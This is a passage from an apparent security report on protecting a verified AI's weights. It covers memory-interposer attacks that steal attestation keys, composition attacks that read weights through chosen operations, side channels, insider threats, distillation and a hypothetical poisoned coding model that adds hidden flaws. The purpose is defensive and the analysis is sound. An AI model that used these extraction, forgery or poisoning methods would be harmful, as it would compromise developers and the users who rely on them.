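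An air-gapped weight enclave can't reach NVIDIA's online services, so the developer would have to run its own verifier with copies of NVIDIA's lists and keep bringing in new ones. Until a new copy arrives, the verifier will accept a chip whose certificate NVIDIA has withdrawn since the last one.

Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall by trying to read every control register they could reach from the server. About 333,000 positions returned data with protection off, but only 1,042 did with it on. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those 1,042 are dangerous.

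The protection slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, on its Blackwell Ultra accelerators and found that the protection reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on how long the questions were and how many the server handled at once. To make up for a 7.5% loss, the developer would need about 8% more accelerators.

### Tapping the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the main processors this scheme depends on. All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and intercepts all the data passing between them.

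| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Processors affected | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | The same, and AMD processors with DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
| What the attacker gains | Intel's attestation key | Reading and writing of protected memory on Intel; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Intel's attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

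Battering RAM's interposer changes the traffic, but only after the server has started, so the start-up checks pass. Its inventors told The Hacker News (2025) that a switch then makes it redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The attacker can save encrypted memory and put it back later, and the processor will decrypt the old contents as if they were current. The module cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) notes that Battering RAM also defeats the firmware fixes chip makers issued after the team's previous attack.

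WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. They work because these processors use *deterministic* encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to recover the key with which an Intel processor vouches for itself. To sign a report, the processor picks a secret random number $k$, cuts it into short pieces, and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table in memory. Suppose the pieces are 4 bits long, so the table has 16 entries. The attacker makes a dictionary of the encrypted forms of those entries, then looks up each encrypted value that the program uses. Every match gives away 4 bits, and 64 matches give away all 256 bits of $k$. If the signature consists of the numbers $r$ and $s$, and $z$ is the fingerprint of the signed report, the private key $d$ follows from

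$$d = \frac{sk - z}{r} \pmod n,$$

where $n$ is a public constant. Listening to one signature was enough.

Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They also needed control of the server's operating system, to direct the data they wanted to the one memory channel they could watch. Confidential computing is supposed to withstand a compromised operating system, so this requirement does little to lessen the threat.

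The three attacks matter for a verified AI because of step 4, where the key server decides which machines to trust, though none of them read weights from an accelerator. A thief can buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to sign reports for a machine with no protection at all. Chuang and colleagues did this, and also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from an accelerator in another computer. If the thief could connect to a key server that accepts any genuine Intel processor, it would give the unprotected machine the key to the weights.

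The developer can close this route by listing its own processors and refusing all others. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list, and Intel (2025) says owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. The thief then has to tap one of the listed servers, perhaps before delivery. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap took 45 minutes to extract its key, so one night in a warehouse would be long enough. The developer would be safer still if the key server answered only over cables that never leave the enclave.

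An attacker could also forge an attestation report without touching a processor. Intel's attestation signatures use P-256, one of the elliptic curves that may be failing, and anyone who can break that curve can forge the signatures.

### The makers' reply

Intel regards these attacks as outside the protection it offers and didn't list them in the public register of flaws. It says an integrity mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

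Both companies had stated these limits beforehand, and they used the weaker encryption so that they could protect more memory. Intel's older design for ordinary computers didn't have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so those chips will always have this weakness.

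NVIDIA's position is harder to defend. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists as a goal that interposers on memory and on the link to the accelerator "cannot leak data or code", and it excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But NVIDIA leaves the main processor's memory to Intel and AMD, who don't promise protection against interposers. A buyer who reads only NVIDIA's paper could easily think the system is protected against an attack using a €50 circuit board.

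A guarded building keeps out most people who might tamper with the hardware, but technicians still come in regularly to replace failed parts. A technician changing a memory module could insert an interposer while appearing to do routine work. Unlike a hardware Trojan, an interposer is visible, so two people can photograph the slots after every repair and compare the pictures with earlier ones.

### What the SL5 Standard asks of an accelerator

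Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that protects the weights even if the attacker controls the server, taps the cables or attacks the chip itself. The weights should arrive encrypted and be readable only inside the accelerator. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator has to block the server's access to the part of its memory that holds the data, and it may restore access only after encrypting the data again.

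| What the accelerator needs | What NVIDIA's Blackwell offers |
|---|---|
| Its own identity and a key store closed to the server | An identity key burned into the silicon |
| Attestation | Yes, typically once, at start-up |
| Memory that the accelerator itself closes to the server | Depends on the main processor's protection |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight accelerators |
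| A signature check on every program, not only firmware | Depends on the main processor's protection |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope |
| No leaks through combinations of permitted operations | No mechanism |

The dependence on the main processor is serious because the confidential virtual machine has full authority to configure the accelerator. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the accelerator's protection, however good the accelerator is. The developer therefore relies on two chip makers when one should be enough, and the 2025 attacks targeted the weaker of the two.

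The last row of the table needs an example. Running a model consists of a long series of small operations, such as multiplying an input by a grid of weights, copying a result, and sending it out. The server decides which operation comes next. Suppose one layer's weights are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and a compromised server asks for two multiplications:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\2&7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&5\\2&7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\7\end{pmatrix}$$

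The model has to multiply and send out results. But if the server can send out these particular results, it has read all four weights. It could read every weight in a layer with 10,000 inputs after 10,000 requests. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack*.

Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways to prevent the weights from leaking. The accelerator's firmware can require operations to run in an approved order, so that results from the middle of the model are never released. Or the developer can combine many operations into one large program, a *fused kernel*, and check that neither this program nor any permitted combination of such programs leaks the weights. Fused kernels need no help from the chip maker but are more work to write. The researchers don't know whether either method is practical for all the work of an AI company, including training and research. Protecting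 a finished AI is much easier, because it repeats the same sequence of operations for every token.

NVIDIA has since put a new generation, Vera Rubin, into full production. One rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. This removes Blackwell's limit of eight accelerators. The main processor is now NVIDIA's own, so a buyer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD, though the accelerators may depend on the main processor as much as before. Encrypted connections don't prevent composition attacks. Before ordering, a developer should ask NVIDIA whether the new processor's memory encryption is deterministic, and whether the company would treat a successful interposer attack as a flaw to fix.

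### Side channels and shielding

Computers unintentionally leak information as they run. A calculation with larger numbers may take longer or draw more current, and every changing current produces a weak radio signal. An attacker who measures these effects, called *side channels*, can sometimes work out the data being processed without breaking any encryption.

Gu and colleagues measured a timing leak on the H100. They timed 4,394 data transfers between the main processor and one of the accelerator's internal processors. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone who controls the server could therefore estimate the size of a transfer without being able to read it. This reveals something about what the accelerator is doing, but far less than an attacker would need to steal the weights. They recommend making every transfer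 take the same time or adding random delays.

They also found that the server can see and change the unencrypted labels on encrypted commands to the accelerator. An intruder might be able to repeat, drop or reorder commands, which could matter more for a verified AI than the timing. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

Radio signals from a chip can reveal the design of the model it is running. In 2024 researchers at North Carolina State University held a probe near a Google Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, while it ran a neural network. They identified the type and settings of each layer with over 99% accuracy, but didn't recover the weights. A data-centre accelerator does far more at once, which makes its signal harder to interpret.

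A verified AI has one disadvantage here, because its weights stay the same through millions of requests and an attacker can average many measurements. Averaging $n$ readings improves the ratio of signal to random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the noise is 10 times as strong as the signal, and the attacker needs the signal to be 10 times as strong as the noise, the ratio must improve by a factor of 100, which requires 10,000 readings. At 1,000 readings a second, that takes ten seconds.

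The SL5 Standard requires shielded racks that reduce the power of a radio signal by a factor of ten billion, and therefore its strength (amplitude) by a factor of 100,000. With this shielding, the attacker needs $10{,}000 \times 100{,}000^2 = 10^{14}$ readings, which would take about 3,200 years.

This calculation holds only for an attacker outside the shield. A probe left inside the rack bypasses the shield, and signals can also leave along power cables, so the protected zones need filtered power too. The shielding also fails whenever a technician opens the rack door. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether every rack needs full shielding, and cheaper racks may be enough in a room that is itself shielded.

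### Stronger protection for the accelerators

**Ascend-CC** is a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. With it, the developer does not have to trust the main processor. The accelerator blocks the server from accessing its memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in the approved sequence, which addresses both of Blackwell's main gaps. Thiergart and colleagues call it promising but give no figure for how much it slows a model down. A Western developer worried about Chinese intelligence would be unlikely to buy Huawei chips, so it would have to persuade its own supplier to adopt the idea while the supplier's next generation of chips is still being designed.

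**CloakLM** (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) is designed to protect weights in an accelerator's memory without new hardware. Accelerators don't encrypt their own memory, even in confidential mode, because that would slow down every calculation. Ordinary software also stores weights in long, orderly stretches, so a thief who gets a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory in small pieces, keeps a map of where they are, shuffles the order in which layers are stored, and limits how fast data can move between the accelerator and the server.

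The weights still reach the model in their normal order, so the arithmetic should be unchanged. For a verified AI, this is an advantage over defences that alter the weights themselves. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM into two widely used programs, PyTorch and vLLM, tested it on Llama and Qwen models, and report nearly normal speed.

CloakLM's weak point is its map, which is small enough to steal quickly. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 40,000 pieces of 2 megabytes each. At two bytes per piece, the map takes up 80 kilobytes, which an intruder could send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in under a second. A determined thief might also reassemble the pieces without the map, by looking for patterns in the numbers. Jain and colleagues accept that CloakLM fails against anyone who controls the operating system of the server running the model, and they aim only to make theft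 more expensive. CloakLM is worth having against someone who taps a cable or reads memory from a neighbouring machine, but a developer shouldn't count it as a main barrier.

**Secure weight modules**, which are sealed devices, would do all of the server's work. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the module eighth in importance and calls for someone to design and build one. Neither the module nor confidential computing is on its list of the ten most cost-effective projects, which takes into account how hard each project is and how much work is already under way.

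A module for a large model would have to be big, because one terabyte of weights needs 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed for users' questions. Everything inside would also have to work for years without a technician. But because the module would accept only a few kinds of request, an attacker would have few to combine in a composition attack.

**Tamper-responding enclosures** erase secrets when somebody tries to open them. Banks have long kept encryption keys in small devices of this kind, wrapped in a mesh of fine wires. Cutting or drilling through the mesh breaks a circuit, which triggers the device to wipe its keys before the attacker can reach them. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around an accelerator's cores and memory, and mention erasure as one possible response.

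Building such an enclosure around AI accelerators is much harder. The eight in an NVIDIA test server may draw up to 1,100 watts each, so the enclosure has to let out nearly 9 kilowatts of heat through openings that a thin probe can't get through. Wiping a key is also not enough, because the weights are unencrypted in the accelerators' memory, and memory chips can keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, especially when cold. The enclosure has to overwrite the weights, using a backup battery if necessary.

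False alarms would also be a nuisance. If each of 1,000 enclosures has a 1% chance per year of a false alarm, the developer will lose a machine's contents about ten times a year and have to load the weights again. An attacker who shakes the racks could set off many alarms on the same day.

| Remedy | What it adds | Measured slowdown | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential computing | Keeps a compromised operating system away from the weights | 1.0–7.5% | On sale |
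| Ascend-CC | Removes the main processor from the trusted parties and checks the order of operations | No figure in the SL5 Standard | Research design |
| CloakLM | Makes stolen memory hard to interpret | "Near-native" speed | Research software |
| Secure weight module | Seals weights and computing in one device | None yet | Proposal |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Erases secrets during a physical attack | Probably none, if cooling is adequate | For small devices that hold keys |

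With today's chips, a developer should turn on confidential computing, release keys only to processors it has listed as its own, run the model as a fixed sequence of operations, and shield the racks. It could also add CloakLM, since the overhead is low enough. In its next contract with a chip maker, it should ask for the features in Ascend-CC.

I trust these protections much less against an attacker who has hours alone with a running server. The chip makers say openly that they don't defend against a skilled attacker with that kind of access. The best substitute available now is to make sure nobody is ever alone with the machines, including the developer's own technicians, who need to open the racks to do their jobs.

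## People and users with legitimate access

Technicians have to open the racks, researchers have to discuss how the AI works, and customers have to ask it questions, so none of them needs to break in to do harm. Staff who can reach the weights could copy or alter them. Staff who know how the developer built the AI could help a rival build another. Customers can only query the AI, but they can train an imitation on its answers.

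### Staff who can reach the weights

Under the rule of *least privilege*, people get only the access their job requires, and only while they need it. For example, a technician who replaces memory modules has to open a rack but doesn't need a login, while an engineer who tunes the software needs a login but not entry to the building. The rule reduces the number of people an enemy could usefully bribe.

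*Two-person approval* means that nobody acting alone can copy the weights, change them or use their keys. If each person with access had a 1% chance of secretly working for an enemy (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance that both people in a given pair did would be 0.01%.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
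| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Two-person approval cuts the risk by a factor of about 11 for a developer with 20 people who have access, but by less than a third for one with 200, so it works best when least privilege keeps that number small. Choosing the second approver at random also helps. If exactly two of the 20 are disloyal, a request from one has only a 1 in 19 chance of going to the other, and otherwise an honest colleague reviews it.

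The two-person rule is weak because it assumes the two people are independent. An intelligence service that has recruited one custodian will ask that person whom to approach next. The rule also fails if the second person approves fifty requests a day without reading them, or if an administrator can switch it off. Thiergart and colleagues want approval software or split keys to enforce the rule.

They also give every job in the company one of five *sensitivity levels*, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. Checks and obligations become stricter with each level:

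| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
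| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on protected systems; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in every approval that concerns the weights. SenL-5 staff may enter the protected zones without an escort, but everyone else, including a technician from the chip maker, must have a SenL-5 escort throughout. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Escorting is the best available protection against someone slipping an interposer under a memory module, provided the escort can recognise one.

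### Bribery, coercion and the limits of private vetting

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job applicants among the ways attackers can get help from insiders. Vetting is most useful against planted applicants and people with obvious money troubles. It does much less against coercion, because an attacker may threaten a custodian's parent abroad months after the custodian was screened and found loyal and solvent, and the next screening may be a year away.

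Two-person approval protects custodians as well as weights, since a blackmailer gains little from someone who can't deliver the weights alone. The developer should also make it safe for employees to report being approached. An employee who expects to be fired for admitting a debt will hide it, which gives a blackmailer something to use.

Monitoring can catch some of the rest, but most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is a spy, and the monitoring flags 90% of spies and 2% of honest staff. It will flag about 20 honest people and probably the spy, so the chance that a flagged employee is the spy is only about 4%. A developer can reasonably suspend that employee's access for a few days while it investigates, but shouldn't assume the person is guilty.

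A private company also has less to base its vetting on than a government does. US agencies judge clearance applicants by a single set of guidelines, which RAND explains in a guide for applicants. They can also consult intelligence files that companies may not see. A later working draft from the SL5 Task Force calls vetting at the highest tiers "an active area of research" and proposes either a formal partnership with the government or the company's own SenL system.

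Private vetting alone is probably not good enough against a leading state. Government vetting would be better, but it can fail too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, passed two lie-detector tests during those years. A developer should use the best vetting it can get and still design its controls to assume that one custodian is disloyal.

### The Ding case

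Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages described the computing systems Google uses to train and run AI, but did not include any model's weights. In 2023, while still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

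In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, after an 11-day trial described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge later threw out the espionage counts, a partial reversal that Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found no proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

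The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, Business Today (2026) reported. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding got past Google's controls on outgoing data for almost a year by pasting text from internal files into the notes program on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading them. The indictment also describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work.

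The SL5 tiers limit second jobs and require employees to give notice of travel. These rules cover what Ding hid, but both depend on the employee telling the truth. Technical limits, such as a work laptop that can't upload to private accounts, would have done more. If a feeble and disorganised thief could keep stealing for a year from one of the most capable technology companies in the world, a trained one could presumably do better. Ding's sentence is also a weak deterrent to anyone who expects a stolen technique to be worth millions.

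### Secrets that people carry in their heads

A developer can forbid staff to keep weights on a laptop, but staff need to know how the AI works to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such know-how *algorithmic insights*. These can concern training a model, improving it afterwards, or running it efficiently.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a trick that takes two sentences to explain, and valuable insights are often short. Experts at a workshop for the study said that an idea as important as the *transformer*, the design behind most language models, could leak through a conversation at a party.

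The study adds six attack methods to RAND's earlier list of attacks on model weights. They include drawing information out of employees in conversation, recruiting former employees, watching a screen over someone's shoulder, and planting training data that later makes a model reveal secrets. The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting former employees and exposed passwords. They ranked methods that involve approaching people as the most serious threat.

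The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second of the study's five levels, teams don't share sensitive work with people who don't need it. The third level has formal compartments with code names and lists of members. At the fourth, the developer separates the compartments cryptographically, so that even an administrator of one can't read another's files. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

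Suppose 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of being disloyal. If they all know everything, the chance that at least one could pass on the whole method is 63%. If the developer divides the method among five teams of 20, a rival needs a disloyal researcher in every team. Each team has an 18.2% chance of including one, so the chance that all five do is $0.182^5$, or 0.02%. But the chance that at least one part leaks is still 63%, and a clever rival may be able to guess the rest. Someone also has to fit the parts together, so a few senior people will know nearly everything.

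An internal AI assistant that can search every team's documents may give a researcher in one compartment the secrets of another. The developer should make the search software return only documents that the person asking is allowed to see. It should also keep the most sensitive insights out of the AI's training data, because it can't later revoke a model's access to what the model has learned.

Not every insight needs to be kept secret, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ones should be. The developer of a verified AI might want to publish its verification methods, since the world is safer if rivals can check their own systems. It might then hide only what would make those systems more powerful, though in practice the two kinds of insight may be hard to separate.

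### Customers who copy the answers

In *distillation*, an imitator sends a long list of questions to the strong model, stores the answers, and trains another model, the *student*, to write the same text. For each token of a stored answer, training reduces a penalty of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the student gave to that token. The penalty is 1.61 if the student gave the token a 20% chance, and 0.22 if it gave 80%. After billions of such corrections, the student answers similar questions much as the strong model would.

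A model trained to imitate another learns more from worked reasoning than from answers alone, so companies often hide their models' reasoning, but this protection can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let researchers move reasoning between models.

Limits on outgoing data do little to stop users from collecting the model's answers. A billion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in about four and a half hours. A terabyte of weights would take 93 days. Rerunning the model to check its answers doesn't help either, because the model did produce all of them.

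### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) puts the total at billions of tokens in millions of exchanges.

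| Company | When, according to the agencies | What it allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning and specialised skills from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Programming and mathematics, including "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Programming and customer-service skills from Claude and GPT-5 |
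| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and programming from Claude and Gemini, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Programming and agent skills from Claude and GPT, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The companies allegedly hid their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers that remove user information, and a grey market of go-betweens known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, noted that this figure had made DeepSeek a global story.

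The accusation is detailed, but outsiders can't check much of it. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list models and skills without showing the account records or traffic behind them. Some details are odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, yet the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released publicly.

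Other sources offer some support for the agencies' claims. Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024, according to Just Security. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations, though both compete with the companies they accuse. Large-scale querying very probably took place. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the "core" of how these companies build models, is much harder to judge from a list of the models they queried.

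None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). It did not address the allegations against any particular company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

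The commerce ministry's point about the technique is fair, since the agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful. They object to its unauthorised use in breach of the providers' terms. But a developer can't expect its terms of use to give much protection against a company in another country, so the developer has to rely on its own countermeasures.

### Countermeasures

The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance and a subscription with far more traffic than one person could produce.

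Sharing information between providers matters most, because a patient imitator can make each account look normal. Ten thousand accounts that each receive 1,000 tokens a day, about a page and a half of text, can collect a billion tokens in 100 days. A developer might notice that the accounts share payment details or ask questions that fit together suspiciously well, but not if the imitator has spread the accounts over several providers.

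Changing the answers given to suspected distillers is a bad idea for a verified AI. If a service has 100 million users and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, 100,000 honest customers will get subtly worse answers without knowing it, perhaps about a medicine or a bridge. Deliberately misleading users may also violate the AI's specification. The agencies say that distillers already test answers for tampering, so the method may not work for long. Slowing down or openly refusing a suspicious account does less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

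The surest countermeasure is one that also protects the weights, which is to offer the public only a weaker model.

### What an imitation inherits

Distillation copies a model's behaviour on the kinds of questions the imitator asked, but doesn't reveal abilities that nobody asked about. It can transfer a good deal of skill in programming or mathematics, as well as tone and habits. It doesn't copy the weights, and a student model that is too small can't learn everything the strong model can do.

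Good behaviour can transfer in the same partial way. If the stored answers include refusals to help with a crime, the student will learn to refuse similar requests, but the imitator chooses the data and can delete the refusals. The White House warned in April that distillation could weaken safety features, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

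The original model's verification doesn't transfer to a student model trained to imitate it, because the student has different weights. Suppose an honest imitator tests the student on a million typical questions and finds no harmful answers. The usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. At a billion questions a day, that still allows up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. The rule also doesn't cover unusual questions or ones an attacker designed to cause trouble.

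An imitation could therefore be nearly as capable as the verified AI and respond in the same style, but with no assurance about how it would behave in new situations. Customers might trust it anyway because it sounds like the original.

### When the person in charge is the threat

All the controls so far are meant to stop people from exceeding their authority, so they don't stop someone from misusing authority they already have. The login would be valid, the code signed and the weights unaltered. A chief executive could order the AI to spy on opponents or help rig an election. A new owner could buy the company for that purpose, or a government could seize it.

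Verification can make misuse by people with legitimate access more dangerous. People who want to do harm on a large scale normally need the cooperation of many others, some of whom will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI that reliably does whatever its controller wants removes the need for that cooperation. If the specification requires only obedience, proving that the AI meets it also proves that the AI will obey terrible orders.

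The specification can include limits that apply to everyone, including the developer. A hostile controller would then try to change the specification or retrain the model, so both need the same strict approval as copying the weights.

Two-person approval doesn't protect against the controller if both approvers work for the controller, who can replace anyone who refuses. The SL5 tiers have the same weakness because the company assigns the levels and runs the checks, so anyone investigating the chief executive would be investigating their own boss. A rule that requires three of five approvals works only if no more than two of the five answer to the same person. The others could come from an independent trust, a regulator and an outside security organisation, each holding a share of a split key.

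Outside approvers are additional targets for spies and may take too long in an emergency. An AI that refuses some of its owner's orders is also harder to correct if the specification turns out to be wrong. The developer could allow any two approvers to pause the AI but require at least four of the five to loosen its limits. A controller who owns the building and employs the guards could still try to remove the safeguards by force, but would have to do so in front of people who can object publicly.

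### What secrecy costs

Guarding the weights of a finished AI hinders research fairly little, because a few dozen custodians can run it while everyone else sends it questions. Guarding know-how hinders research much more. At the fifth level for algorithmic insights, researchers can't work remotely, face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that keeping people in separate compartments is particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Their experts mostly accepted that defending against states required strong and very expensive measures, but disagreed about whether the insights were worth it.

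Strict vetting also limits whom a developer can hire. A developer that excludes everyone with family abroad loses many of the best researchers, and those who remain may still be vulnerable because of their debts.

Reduced outside scrutiny may be the most serious drawback. The fourth level for insights includes reviews of what staff publish and rules on their use of social media. These measures make leaks less likely, but a hostile controller could use them to silence a warning. Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a mistake in the specification. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular mistake, five reviewers have a 67% chance of catching it.

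Letting those five reviewers in needn't be very dangerous. Even if the developer gave them the same rights as its 20 custodians, the chance of at least two disloyal people would rise only from 1.7% to 2.6% under the earlier assumptions. Reviewers need fewer rights than custodians, since they can read the specification and the proof outside the enclave and test the AI inside it under escort, without being able to approve a copy.

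A developer can publish most of the specification too, since a thief gains little from knowing what the AI will refuse to do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection as early as their second level. For a verified AI, employees should be able to report misuse to someone outside the company whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

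## Detecting tampering and surviving sabotage

An employee can report an order to misuse the AI, but may never notice a change that an intruder makes to it. A secret change can be more useful to an attacker than a stolen copy, because it lets them influence everyone who relies on the AI, whereas a thief still has to find a use for the copy.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it work for the attacker. It illustrates subversion with a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese agents poison the training data of a popular coding model so that it adds subtle flaws only to software that looks American. The developer finds out nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which of the new code is safe. A verified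 AI would be even more useful for such an attack, because people check a model's work less when they trust it.

An attacker could leave the verified weights untouched and instead change the program that picks each token, the standing instructions that the developer puts before every question, or the notes that the AI keeps from one task to the next. The verification result would then no longer apply.

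### From the finished file to the running machine

The developer can first check for tampering by computing a fingerprint of the weights with a hash function and comparing it with the one recorded when they were verified. A common kind of fingerprint has 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing one bit in a terabyte changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, and making a different file with the same fingerprint would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. Staff can keep the 64 characters on paper in several safes, where no hacker can reach them. They should compute the new fingerprint on a separate machine that reads the disk directly, in case an intruder controls the server's operating system.

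A fingerprint doesn't show who approved a file. Banerjee and Aarne worry about *model swaps*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. They recommend fingerprints and signatures on the saved versions at each stage of development. For a verified AI, the approvers should sign one list that includes the fingerprints of the weights, the programs, the standing instructions, the specification and the verification results. If they signed each item separately, an attacker could combine approved weights with an approved program that nobody had verified together. The list also needs a version number so that the machines can reject older releases, which still have valid signatures but may have flaws that are now widely known.

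The signature also doesn't show that the finished program came from the source code people reviewed. *Reproducible builds* address this. Two teams remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date, then compile the same source on separate machines. The resulting files must match bit for bit, so an attacker has to compromise both machines in the same way to go undetected.

No comparable check exists for the weights of a large model. Repeating the training would cost as much as doing it the first time, and small rounding differences would produce different weights anyway. The best substitute is a record of how the developer made the original weights. Each entry lists the data, the code and the saved weights at one stage, plus the fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who changes an old entry also changes its fingerprint, so the next entry no longer matches. If an outside organisation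 holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, an intruder can't rewrite the whole record undetected.

When a server starts, attestation can confirm that its firmware and programs match the signed list. The weights then stay in the accelerators' memory for days or months.

### One flipped bit

The common 16-bit format for weights, FP16, has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent $e$ and ten for a fraction $f$. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is

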